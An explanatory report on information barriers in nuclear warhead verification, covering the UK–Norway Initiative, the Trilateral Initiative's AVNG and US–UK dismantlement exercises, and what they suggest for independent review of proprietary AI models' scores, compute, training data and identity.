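# Information barriers from nuclear warhead verification as models for reviewing proprietary AI

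## What warhead inspectors and AI reviewers need to confirm without seeing

Nuclear warhead verification checks whether an object that a state declares to be a nuclear weapon, or part of one, really is. Weapons laboratories have built equipment for this since the late 1980s, but the owner of a warhead will not let an outsider look at it. Their main solution is the information barrier, a set of technical and procedural measures that take in secret data and release only a non-secret answer, in a form both sides agreed on beforehand. Artificial intelligence now poses a similar problem, because companies keep their most capable models private, along with the methods and data behind them, while governments and the public want assurance about what those models can do and how the companies made them.

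MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, reduce warhead verification to two steps. The owner of an item makes a declaration about it, and another party verifies the declaration "without observing any sensitive information". They write that the whole difficulty lies in that last phrase. Measuring radioactive material inside a closed container is otherwise routine. Inspectors do it with drums of nuclear waste and with spent reactor fuel, and both sides can read the same detector. When the container holds a warhead, the detector may be the same model, but the owner can't show anyone the reading.

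Arms-control treaties have mostly avoided inspecting warheads. As Yan and Glaser explain in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, the agreements between the United States and Russia counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to find, and attributed a number of warheads to each. No such agreement has been in force since New START, which limited US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, as Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) recounts. A treaty that capped the total number of warheads, including those in storage, would require inspections of individual weapons. No treaty of that kind exists, so most experience with warhead measurement comes from research projects and staged exercises.

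### Why the owners keep secrets

In this report, "host" means the party that holds the secret object to be examined, either a weapon state or an AI developer. "Inspector" means the party that needs to be convinced, such as a visiting team from another country or, for AI, an expert panel.

A weapon state has both national security and legal reasons for keeping warhead information secret. Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, forbids nuclear-weapon states to assist any non-nuclear-weapon state "in any way" to make a nuclear weapon. Article II forbids non-nuclear-weapon states to seek or receive such assistance. A British official and a Norwegian inspector would therefore both be barred from an exchange in which the official showed the inspector how a warhead works. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*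 (2015) gives both national security and the treaty as reasons for refusing inspectors unrestricted access to warheads.

Plutonium comes in several isotopes, variants of the element that differ in atomic weight, and a host may regard even the exact mixture in its warheads as sensitive. US law treats information about weapon design as classified by default, a doctrine known as "born secret", but the exceptions can be hard to predict. Yan and Glaser note that the United States has declassified the statement that four kilograms of plutonium would, hypothetically, be enough for one explosive device.

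AI developers guard their models' weights, training code and training data. The weights are the numbers a model acquired in training, and anyone who copies them and has suitable chips can run the model. A competitor could use the methods in the training code and data to build something similar. Theft and competition are reason enough to hide all three, but there is also a security argument. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats algorithms and data as information that should not spread, much as governments treat weapon designs, and cites "born secret" as a precedent. The AI host may be worse off than the nuclear host in one respect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the view that releasing trained weights creates a proliferation risk with no direct nuclear parallel.

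The legal position also differs, because a company can agree by contract to show its trade secrets to a reviewer it chooses, while a weapon state bound by Article I cannot make an exception to the prohibition for an inspector from a non-nuclear state. The harder cases are those in which a leak would help a hostile government or a criminal do harm, because that harm would extend well beyond the company that agreed to the review.

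Inspections can themselves leak secrets. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) predicts that users of AI chips will resist verification for fear of exposing data and software to spies and saboteurs, and adds that states lived with similar or worse fears in the nuclear case. That is true of some agreements but not others. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspections were useful, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The two governments never agreed on a comprehensive ban, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

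### Secret measurement in, green or red light out

MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* gives the simplest picture of an information barrier. A detector measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer turns the measurement into a secret figure and compares it with a threshold that is not secret. A green light comes on if the figure agrees with the host's declaration, and a red light comes on if it does not. The detector and the comparison sit inside the barrier. Only the display, controls and power supply are accessible from outside.

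In the 1990s the United States and Russia worked on ways to check plutonium from dismantled weapons at Mayak, a Russian storage site built with American money. *A Dictionary for Transparency* (Kouzes, 2001) defines weapons-grade plutonium for that site as plutonium with a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. The usual ratio in weapons-grade material is about 0.06. Suppose a container holds plutonium with that ratio. The machine turns on the green light because 0.06 is below 0.1. The inspector learns only that the ratio is below 0.1, and would have seen the same light at 0.03 or 0.09. Russia eventually chose to store only plutonium that it had converted into non-classified forms, so nobody used these checks on weapon components at Mayak.

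The threshold must be fixed. A single reading of the light reveals at most one yes-or-no answer, but an inspector who could reset the threshold might try 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.075, halving the remaining range each time. If the detector were precise enough, ten readings would narrow the secret figure to about a thousandth of its original range. The parties therefore agree on the tests in advance, and the machine must not run any others. The same arithmetic would apply to a panel that could put unlimited yes-or-no questions to a hidden AI model.

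MacArthur sets three requirements for an information barrier. It must protect classified information, let the inspector reach a credible and independent conclusion, and keep working for as long as the parties need it. Engineers had thoroughly studied systems that combined reliability with either of the other two requirements, but had not done the same for systems that had to meet all three. The first two requirements are in tension because, as MacArthur, Hauck and Thron note, a barrier that excels at protecting the host's secrets also excels at hiding from the inspector any evidence that could confirm the declaration.

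### The terms, with a warhead as the example

An attribute check tests one object against an agreed threshold or range. "More than 2 kg of plutonium" is an attribute, and so is the isotope ratio at Mayak. Such a check needs no stored secrets, but it cannot distinguish one type of warhead from another, and a plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium might pass it.

A template comparison tests whether an object matches the stored signature of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. The signature is usually a pattern of gamma rays, and practitioners sometimes call the reference item the "golden warhead". The two sides don't have to agree on a number of kilograms, but someone must protect the stored signature between inspections because it contains design information. According to Yan and Glaser, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes and best suited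 to inspecting many warheads of one type, while attributes suit a mixed collection with features in common.

Neither method establishes that the object first presented is what the host says it is, a gap known as the initialization problem. A match shows only that two items are alike. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, describes the worst case, in which every item a host has ever declared could match every other and all of them could be equivalent to an empty container. One proposed remedy is to pick the reference item at random from warheads on deployed missiles, presumably because a state would be reluctant to deploy missiles with dummy warheads.

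Authentication is the inspector's assurance that the equipment gives accurate results. Inspectors worry about a hidden switch that makes the equipment work properly during tests but accept a false item during the real inspection. Tolk (2007) warns in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* that ordinary performance testing will not find such a switch. Inspectors therefore also want to read the source code, buy components anonymously and take randomly chosen units away to dismantle.

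Certification gives the host assurance that the equipment is safe to use and leaks no secrets. Leaks can be indirect. In Tolk's example, the display shows only a light, but an observer could infer that the source inside is strong if the machine finishes counting early. Certification and authentication conflict in practice because each side wants to be the last to have private access to the machine before it measures a warhead.

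Managed access is the set of rules and preparations that let inspectors into a sensitive site while hiding what they may not see. Norwegian inspectors experienced it in December 2010 during an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, part of the programme that also produced a jointly built pass/fail instrument for plutonium. The hosts did not provide the building's design plans and would not discuss how the warhead containers were built. The inspectors could not identify routes by which someone might divert material, and they left unsure whether the host could fool a detector in that room. Inspectors who do not understand the room may learn little even from an instrument that works perfectly.

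### Properties an AI panel might have to confirm

AI reviewers would need something to check in place of plutonium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests a wide range of claims that outsiders might want to verify without exposing proprietary information, including the properties of a training run, the results of evaluations and the amount of computing power in use. It also cautions that many properties of advanced models are difficult to verify directly, even for their developers. Claims that reduce to a number or a match are better suited to a green light than "this model is safe," and four of them will serve as test cases.

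AI reviewers may need to confirm that a model's test score is below a limit. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives the example of an agreement under which a finished model must score below some threshold on benchmarks of AI research ability. This resembles an attribute check, with the model in place of the warhead and the benchmark in place of the detector. But the inspector may also need to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who saw them beforehand could prepare the model for them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes an arrangement in which the developer supplies a private model, the evaluator supplies a private test set, and each learns only the final result.

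A review panel may also need to confirm that training compute, the amount of arithmetic chips perform to train a model, stayed below a threshold. *Proving the Negative* works through a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. Checking that a declared run stayed below the threshold involves only known chips. It is much harder to confirm that nobody carried out a larger run elsewhere, because that involves every chip the host might own, and a meter in one data centre cannot rule out runs in other places.

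A panel might also have to confirm that a developer left certain data out. The same paper on research restrictions gives the example of a rule that computer code may make up at most 5 per cent of the training data, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. To check this, the panel would have to establish which data the developer used, then sort them into code and everything else. Sorting them requires a definition of code that handles borderline cases, such as a textbook chapter with programs printed in it. A total exclusion is stricter still, because the panel would have to confirm that the developer used none of the excluded data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes such negative claims among those that specially designed hardware might one day support.

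The last test case is identity, or whether the public is using the model that the panel reviewed. This is a template comparison with the reviewed model as the reference item, and it has the same initialization problem, since a company could submit a tamer model than the one it sells. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from Lucid Computing, one of the start-ups building tools for this check. The software would run in a protected part of an AI chip and report only whether a specific model is running. Confirming this for every copy in use is harder. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), any check on all uses of a model would probably require substantial access and tight security around the developer's operations.

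Interest in using nuclear verification as a model for AI has grown during 2026. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, argues that the long and difficult history of weapons verification can help efforts to verify limits on AI, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that rules can constrain frontier development in ways that can be independently audited. However, War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* points out that the AI dialogue and incident channel Washington and Beijing agreed to in September have no means of verification. The comparison also calls for caution because warhead inspectors measure physical quantities that trained experts can check against objective standards, whereas *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method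 for detecting harmful behaviour in AI before it appears.

Could an expert panel confirm a score, a compute total, an exclusion or an identity without seeing the weights, code or data? If the check gave a green light, how much should people outside the panel rely on it?

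## The UK–Norway Initiative: a jointly built pass/fail instrument

At the 2005 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the British government said it was interested in working with other governments on ways to verify nuclear arms control. Norway took up the offer. In late 2006 the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, the British Ministry of Defence and VERTIC, a non-governmental organisation that studies verification, set up a technical exchange. In early 2007 British officials and scientists from the Atomic Weapons Establishment met staff from four Norwegian bodies: the radiation authority, the Institute for Energy Technology, the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and the seismic centre NORSAR. They agreed they could work together without exchanging classified information. In 2010 the two countries described the project as the first attempt by a nuclear-weapon state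 and a non-nuclear-weapon state to collaborate on this kind of research. VERTIC followed the project as an independent observer.

The Norwegian researchers wanted to find out what a country without nuclear weapons could do to increase confidence in another country's disarmament. In *NWS and NNWS*, Høibråten (2011) asked what the alternative was: "Should we all just trust that the nuclear weapons states disarm?"

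### Joint design and its price

The project addressed the authentication problem through joint design. Because the instrument's only output is a coloured light, Norway and the United Kingdom considered it essential that both sides design it, so that each would know what had to happen inside before the light came on. If the Atomic Weapons Establishment had built the instrument alone and lent it to the Norwegians, the Norwegians could not have told whether a green light came from a measurement of plutonium or from a hidden switch.

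The treaty's ban on sharing weapon information also shaped the work. In their 2015 paper, Norway and the United Kingdom state that nobody discussed or used proliferative information at any point, "either explicitly or tacitly". The team could therefore publish its method. Only the data entering the machine during an inspection had to stay secret, which is much less to protect than a secret machine. An AI developer and a review panel could likewise write the test software together using a public model and bring in the secret weights only for the final run.

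The drawback was that the British scientists could not tell the Norwegians what a real warhead would look like to the detector. A British engineer who knew that some feature of a real weapon would upset the measurement presumably could not even steer the design away from the problem, because that would have hinted at the feature.

### From gamma rays to a green light

The instrument consists of a germanium detector and a lightweight, battery-powered electronic unit. Each isotope of plutonium gives off gamma rays at characteristic energies, and the detector measures the energy of each ray it absorbs. The electronic unit counts the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum, a graph with peaks at the characteristic energies. Software fits curves to the peaks to estimate how much of the radiation came from each isotope, then calculates the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240. A green light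 comes on if the ratio is above the agreed threshold, and a red light comes on otherwise. The 2010 design deleted all the collected data as soon as it displayed the result.

The rule for the Mayak storage site set a maximum ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The UK–Norway instrument uses a minimum ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, so Mayak's limit of 0.1 would become 10, and the usual weapons-grade ratio of 0.06 would become about 17.

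A green light does not show how much plutonium is in the container. In 2009, the UK-Norway Initiative listed mass among the attributes inspectors might want to check, and the team hoped to add it later. But an instrument can only test a measurement against what the host has declared, so it cannot check mass if the host will not declare one. The version the two governments described in 2015 still tested only for plutonium of the right grade.

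The team built two prototypes from the joint design, one at the Atomic Weapons Establishment and one in Norway. They first programmed both to recognise cobalt-60, a radioactive isotope that stood in for plutonium in the early exercises. This let the two countries practise without handling weapon material. It was also a much easier test, because cobalt-60 emits gamma rays mainly at two well-separated energies. Plutonium isotopes emit them at many closely spaced energies, and the software has to work out the proportions of the isotopes as well as detect them.

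The team tested the instrument on plutonium later, in autumn 2012, at a licensed nuclear site at Dounreay in Scotland. The samples weighed several hundred grams each and had a range of isotope ratios, and inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear safeguards authority, observed the measurements. The team then modified the instrument to make its results more accurate and, in 2014, tested the improved analysis on internationally recognised plutonium standards. According to Norway and the United Kingdom, these tests allowed the team to evaluate how often the instrument would wrongly pass or fail a sample in a laboratory, but their paper gives no figure for either rate.

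### Checking the box against the blueprint

After two parties agree on a design, they still have to establish that the machine matches it. The team used standard commercial components and divided the electronics into modules. Before a measurement, an inspector can ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed. After the measurement, the inspector can check every module except the one that processed the data, because it handled the host's secrets.

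Software is harder to inspect than circuit boards. The team wrote two versions of the same calculation, one in Ada, a high-level programming language, and one in assembly code, to find out whether one would be easier to authenticate. An inspector can follow Ada source code fairly easily but then has to trust the compiler, which translates it into machine instructions and could in principle add instructions that are not in the source code. Assembly code corresponds almost line for line to the machine's instructions, so the inspector can compare the two directly, but reading it is slow and mistakes are easy to miss. The 2015 paper does not state which version was better.

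Reviewing the source code is useful only if the machine is running that code. *Cryptography for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) explains that the inspector can't confirm this by having the machine calculate and display a fingerprint of its own software, because a compromised computer will display the fingerprint the inspector expects. The paper suggests comparing the machine with a trusted one using a keyed fingerprint, which depends on a secret number as well as on the software. If the inspector chooses the number on the spot, the machine cannot have stored the answer beforehand. It might still calculate the answer from a clean copy of the software hidden in its memory, so the inspector also needs to know that the hardware has no room for such a copy, which is a good reason to keep the electronics simple.

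### A reading near the threshold

Even an instrument that nobody has tampered with will sometimes give the wrong pass/fail result. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration.

Suppose the threshold is 10 and the instrument's readings scatter around the true ratio in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two in three readings fall within 0.5 of the truth. A container with a true ratio of 10.4 should pass, but about 21 per cent of the time its reading would fall below 10 and the red light would come on, a false fail. A container at 9.6 should fail, but would get a green light equally often, a false pass. The parties could reduce false passes by programming the instrument to require a reading of at least 10.8, though containers with true ratios just above 10 would then fail much more often.

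| True ratio | Correct result | Chance of green if the reading must exceed 10 | Chance of green if the reading must exceed 10.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6 | Red | 21% | 1% |
| 10.4 | Green | 79% | 21% |
| 17 | Green | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

As the bottom row shows, the parties could avoid most of the trouble by setting the threshold well below the ratio of the host's actual material. But a wider gap gives a cheating host more room to substitute lower-grade plutonium. Counting for longer also helps, because random scatter shrinks with the square root of the counting time. A measurement four times as long would halve the standard deviation and cut the 21 per cent error rates to about 5 per cent.

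Repeating the measurement is riskier for the host. If an inspector ran the test 100 times on the container at 10.4 and got 79 green lights, anyone who knew the instrument's scatter could work out from the lights alone that the secret ratio was about 10.4, give or take 0.1. The parties would therefore have to limit the number of runs as well as fix the threshold. An AI panel would be in a similar position if a model's test score fell close to an agreed limit, because a score based on only a few hundred questions has its own margin of error.

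Longer counting does not reduce errors that push every reading in the same direction, such as those from other radioactive material nearby. Reistad, Syed and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier*, re-examined the project's spectra from plutonium samples and found a few discrepancies in how the software fitted peaks. They also concluded that the designers had paid too little attention to background radiation, and they examined how other radioactive sources might spoof the instrument. Syed, Hustveit and colleagues (2021), in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*, tried the method on used reactor fuel, which contains many other radioactive substances. The results agreed well with PC-FRAM, an established program for the same kind of analysis, although the other substances caused some discrepancies.

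Both sets of findings were preliminary, and their abstracts give no rates of false passes or false fails. They are still useful evidence for joint design, because Norwegian scientists found weaknesses in a machine their own country had helped to build. They had the data and the project's published algorithm, so they could examine the machine in a way that a sealed box supplied by the host would not have allowed.

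Laboratory error rates are also hard for an inspector to apply. Testers measure them by counting how often the light is wrong for known samples, but an inspector in the field has to infer from the light what an unknown object is. Norway and the United Kingdom called interpreting such results the project's remaining challenge.

### Torland and Luvania

The project's other half, besides the instrument, was managed access, which the two countries practised in three exercises built around an imaginary treaty. In the scenario, Torland, a nuclear-weapon state, had declared it would dismantle its last ten "Odin" bombs and invited inspectors from Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons, to verify the dismantling of one.

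For the first two exercises the countries swapped roles. Norway played Torland in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. This let each side experience the other's difficulties, and it meant that no Norwegian entered a British weapons site. The Luvanians made a familiarisation visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to follow a mock bomb through several days of dismantling. The cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's "pit", the core of fissile material.

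The inspectors were not allowed to watch the sensitive steps, so they had to establish a chain of custody, an unbroken record showing that the item leaving each stage was the one that had entered it. They swept the rooms for radiation, sealed them, and checked everything that went in or out. They mixed glitter into the adhesive on the seals to give each one a random pattern that would be very hard to copy, and later compared photographs of the patterns to see whether anyone had replaced a seal. They used the information barrier on the container that supposedly held the bomb or its pit, and ordinary detectors to check that all the other containers were empty.

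The barrier gave the right result in all four uses. Luvania reported high confidence that the declared objects had moved through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had lost no secrets. Sealing and escorting were less reliable. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found vehicles almost impossible to seal. The inspectors at times outnumbered their escorts, so some of them had the chance to take measurements unsupervised. They did not authenticate the equipment the host supplied, so the exercise did not test whether a dishonest host could have rigged it.

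The inspectors also could not confirm that the object had been an Odin bomb in the first place, so the initialization problem remained unsolved. They saw its outer casing and received a partly redacted history with serial numbers and dates, but a host can forge such records. Norway and the United Kingdom acknowledged that the instrument could show only that an object's measured attributes were consistent with a weapon.

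The December 2010 exercise was deliberately less friendly. Britain now played Torland at an Atomic Weapons Establishment site, in a low-security building made up to look like a sensitive one. The planners told the hosts to put security first and to react to requests without volunteering help. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access* reports that safety rules for explosives and radiation allowed only four Norwegian inspectors in at a time, for no more than 75 minutes. The inspectors took "the facility" to mean the room with the container, but the hosts meant the whole building, including the area where visitors changed into protective clothing. Changing therefore used up a good part of the visit.

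The two sides had also misunderstood each other about what the building was for. The inspectors expected a weapons store, but it was an area Torland had set aside for inspections, and the hosts would not reveal where the real store was or what it looked like. The inspectors had no floor plans and were not allowed to watch the transport of weapons, so they left without knowing how the operations in the building fitted into the rest of the dismantling process.

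The inspectors had also hoped to plan how to use the information barrier there. This was difficult because the hosts refused to discuss the container's construction, and its walls would affect the gamma rays. The hosts would also allow only tightly controlled measurements of the container's size. When the inspectors asked to measure the background radiation in the building, the hosts worried that a reading might reveal what went on there. Reistad and colleagues later found that the instrument's designers had neglected background radiation.

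A trial of random selection went better. The inspectors picked two sets of seals from the host's supply, took one set away to pull apart, and kept the other in a clear plastic bag so that it would stay visible until someone applied it. Both sides still lost sight of the seals at some points.

The inspectors completed their tasks, but with low confidence in the results. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that a cooperative host increases confidence. That is plausible, but the comparison with 2009 is loose because the planners had changed the site, the teams and the safety rules as well as the host's attitude, and the 2010 exercise covered only a first visit. The exercise does show how easily a host can, without lying, keep an inspector uninformed by applying reasonable-sounding rules.

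### Trust without confidence

Inspectors and hosts grew friendlier during the 2009 exercise. The Luvanian inspectors also became aware that the wider world would judge their conclusions, and they felt more pressure to deliver what the two sides had agreed. The friendliness and the pressure are both reasons to ask whether the inspectors' high confidence came only from the evidence.

Researchers at King's College London, who worked with the project on this question, distinguished trust from confidence. Confidence is what a person knows to be true from evidence, while trust is what a person believes because of positive expectations about someone else's motives. A state might trust a partner completely but have almost no ability to detect cheating, or have very little trust but be sure that it would notice. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that verification has to produce high confidence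 regardless of how much the parties trust each other, and they warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse trust with confidence.

Their list of what had increased inspectors' confidence included secure custody of the item, knowledge of how the site operated, and a host that actively tried to help. The last item is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a cheating host also has every reason to be helpful. Help should increase confidence only when it gives inspectors something they can check.

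At a workshop in London in December 2011, delegates from twelve non-nuclear-weapon states and the United States discussed how much confidence would be enough. The UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* records no agreed answer. The delegates accepted that inspectors with restricted access will never reach 100 per cent confidence, and they discussed building it up in layers from many separate pieces of evidence. They also remarked that real inspections might be more hostile than the exercises, and that the Norwegians' excellent English had contributed to the project's success.

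From 2013 the project ran exercises for students in Norway, partly so that King's College could study trust and confidence under more controlled conditions. The researchers varied the technical information available to participants and the human factors that might affect trust, then used questionnaires, interviews and focus groups to see how the inspectors' assessments changed. By April 2015 the project had run six exercises, with students from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight by the following year. King's College was still analysing the data at the time of the 2015 paper and planned to publish the results, so the paper's account of what builds or erodes confidence is based on the project's three managed access exercises. Those involved a small number of experts who mostly knew what the planners were trying to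 learn.

Reistad, who worked at the Institute for Energy Technology, still described the whole area as "scientifically unexplored" in 2016, with few laboratories and few approaches tried. By then the project's participants, who had set out to develop specific technical solutions, had come to believe that the usefulness of any instrument depended on the treaty it served and on how much the host was willing to disclose. The device could confirm weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory, but Norway and the United Kingdom stressed that it was "a research tool" for learning how two parties can build equipment they both trust, and that several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

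## The Trilateral Initiative and the US–UK dismantlement exercise

The UK–Norway team tested its instrument on laboratory samples and on a cobalt source that stood in for plutonium. Two projects involving the United States came closer to the conditions of a real inspection. The first, the Trilateral Initiative, ran from 1996 to 2002. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, worked out how the agency could check weapon plutonium that was still in classified forms. In the second, in 2010 and 2011, the United States and Britain rehearsed dismantling a warhead, using a mock-up that contained real fissile material.

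### Plutonium the IAEA could not look at

Russia's atomic energy minister, the US energy secretary and the head of the IAEA launched the initiative (*Progress Report on IAEA-US-Russia Trilateral Initiative*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1997). Thomas Shea, who led the IAEA's side, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the two states wanted to be able to place classified plutonium under the agency's monitoring irreversibly and indefinitely. The IAEA's usual detectors would have revealed too much about the plutonium.

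The two countries could have converted their surplus weapon parts into unclassified forms before opening them to ordinary inspection. Shea (2001), in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*, warned that this might take decades and that controls delayed so long would not be very useful. Starting earlier required an information barrier that would satisfy an agency whose staff come from many countries, most without nuclear weapons.

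### Inside the AVNG

Russian, American and IAEA specialists began work on the equipment in December 1997. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the system they specified, the AVNG, which combines neutron counting with gamma-ray spectrometry. It checks whether a container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, and whether the plutonium's mass exceeds a threshold. The specialists had not set the threshold by 2001 and expected it to depend on the stock under inspection. The finished machine used a threshold of 2 kilograms (*Testing the AVNG*).

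A germanium gamma-ray detector, like the one in the UK–Norway instrument, can determine whether plutonium is present and measure its isotope ratio. Measuring the mass requires a second detector. Some plutonium-240 nuclei split spontaneously, and each releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. The AVNG's neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in such bursts, and the computer uses this to estimate the mass of plutonium-240. It then uses the isotope ratio to calculate the total plutonium mass.

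Suppose, using invented numbers, that the neutron counter finds 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray detector finds a ratio of 0.06. The container must hold 150 ÷ 0.06 = 2,500 grams of plutonium-239. Ignoring the minor isotopes, the total is 2.65 kilograms, and the mass light turns green. If the gamma-ray detector had wrongly given a ratio of 0.08, the calculated total would have been about 2.03 kilograms, barely enough to pass. An error in that detector can therefore affect the mass light as well as the ratio light.

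The computer must hold secret figures from both detectors during this calculation. The specification therefore called for both detectors to measure at the same time, which shortens the time the secrets spend in memory. The computers have no hard drives. Their software is stored on read-only chips, and the secret data is held in memory that loses its contents when the power is off.

The computer compares each result with its threshold, and only a yes or no may leave the system. The answers pass through a data barrier, a device that lets signals travel in only one direction, and a second data barrier protects the line that carries commands in. The operator's only inputs are simple switches that start a calibration, a background measurement, a check of the neutron counter or a verification measurement. Shielded cabinets stop stray radio signals from carrying secrets out. The finished system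 stood in a shielded room, and the operators closed the enclosure door on each container before measuring it.

A separate device, the security watchdog, controls the power. If anyone intrudes while the machine is handling secret data, the watchdog cuts the power, which erases the memory. The power stays off until the operators have taken the machine out of secure mode and a waiting period has passed.

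### Open mode and secure mode

In secure mode, the inspector sees only the yes/no answers. In open mode, which is for samples that are not secret, the inspector can read the raw data and follow the calculation. An inspector who has watched the machine measure a known sample correctly in open mode has some reason to trust it in secure mode, because the detectors and computers should run the same way in both. Their only connection to the watchdog is the power supply, so they receive no signal that an item is secret.

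In the summer of 2000, American laboratories demonstrated this approach to Russian visitors using a prototype that checked six attributes. They measured two unclassified plutonium samples in open mode, then switched to secure mode and measured a classified weapon component. Still in secure mode, they remeasured one of the two samples, chosen by the Russians. If that sample's results matched in both modes, that would be evidence that switching modes did not affect the results.

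The additional attributes made it harder to substitute other plutonium for a weapon part. The plutonium could not be oxide, had to date from before 1997, and had to be symmetrical enough that every bank of neutron detectors read within 15 per cent of the average. The mass threshold, however, was only 500 grams. It revealed nothing secret, because the United States had declassified the fact that all its plutonium pits contain at least that much, but a host with heavier pits could have withheld the excess. *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues, 2001) specified a four-attribute system for the Mayak storage site, with metallic form as the fourth attribute, but Mayak never used it on weapon components.

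The American prototypes also exposed a weakness in the reasoning behind the two modes. The case for trusting secure mode is that the machine behaves as it does in open mode, but Langner and colleagues report intermittent faults that occurred only in secure mode. The engineers spent a lot of time looking for the causes because secure mode shut off the diagnostic information they needed. An inspector outside the barrier could not have told such faults from tampering.

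The team considered giving the host a private display of error codes, with a data barrier to stop the host from using the connection to interfere with the machine. This would make repairs easier without exposing secrets to the inspector, but the inspector would have to rely on the host to explain why a measurement failed. Even error messages can create a conflict between certification and authentication, because the inspector needs a detailed message to judge whether the machine is sound, but that message might reveal something about the item.

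Test samples present a similar difficulty. Inspectors normally calibrate a detector on verified samples that resemble the items they will inspect. Here they could verify only non-secret samples, which might differ greatly from a weapon part. The plan in 2001 was for Russia to produce both the machine and the reference samples. The IAEA could have measured those samples independently, since they were not secret, but the host would still have known which one was in the chamber. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how to keep this from the host, and a dishonest host could use the knowledge to make a rigged machine give the right answers.

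The Trilateral specialists proposed a pulse simulator, which imitates a detector's output and would let an inspector test the electronics without the host's samples. It would not test the detectors. *AVNG authentication features* recommends that inspectors also learn in detail how the system works and that the parties choose the order of measurements at random, which would make it harder for a host to prepare answers in advance.

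### A machine without an agreement

Political changes ended the initiative. The 2000 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had called for its completion, but elections then brought new leaders to the United States and Russia. Shea recalls that the incoming administrations decided to end the effort, "call it a success, and walk away". The parties had drafted a model agreement but never put it into effect. The equipment was also not ready for use. In autumn 2001, the parties had still not settled the mass threshold or finished arranging the contracts for a prototype in Russia.

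Work on the AVNG continued for years after the initiative ended. According to Smith's *AVNG*, all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and VNIIEF, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory in Sarov, built it. The laboratory tested it on plutonium samples with masses and isotope ratios above and below the thresholds. *AVNG System Demonstration* describes how VNIIEF showed the complete system to American and Russian observers in June 2009. The IAEA never used it to verify weapon plutonium under the initiative, and it is unclear what happened to the machine after the demonstration.

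A Russian weapons laboratory had therefore built the AVNG, the machine that was supposed to check Russian plutonium. Outsiders had a shared specification to compare the machine with, but they would still have needed to establish that the laboratory had followed it. MacArthur and colleagues describe the AVNG as a partial demonstration of joint development that explored some of the issues but was not truly joint.

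### Tachonia inspects Avalonia

Britain and the United States could experiment more freely because a 1958 agreement allows them to exchange nuclear weapon secrets. They could test equipment on real warheads, since a barrier that failed would reveal secrets only to people authorised to have them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, describes fifteen years of this work in a joint report with Britain.

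Earlier US–UK exercises showed that verification could depend heavily on people. At a joint measurement session in 2005, specialists compared their readings with declarations about each object and could answer "consistent", "inconsistent" or "cannot tell". A barrier with only a red and a green light has to show one or the other even in doubtful cases. When British visitors toured Pantex, an American warhead plant, in 2006, the staff gave scripted answers, and the visitors at first wondered whether they were talking to real employees. In a 2008 exercise, a physicist from Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, did the information barrier's job by hand. A person can replace the machine only if the host trusts them to keep secrets and the inspector trusts them to report honestly.

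The two countries spent about 18 months preparing the larger exercise. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes how the Americans played Tachonia, the inspecting country, and the British played Avalonia, the host. The teams negotiated which equipment the inspectors would use to measure radiation and maintain the chain of custody, then agreed on detailed procedures. In November 2011 the inspectors went to Burghfield, a British warhead assembly site, to follow the dismantling of a realistic mock-up with real fissile material and simulated explosives.

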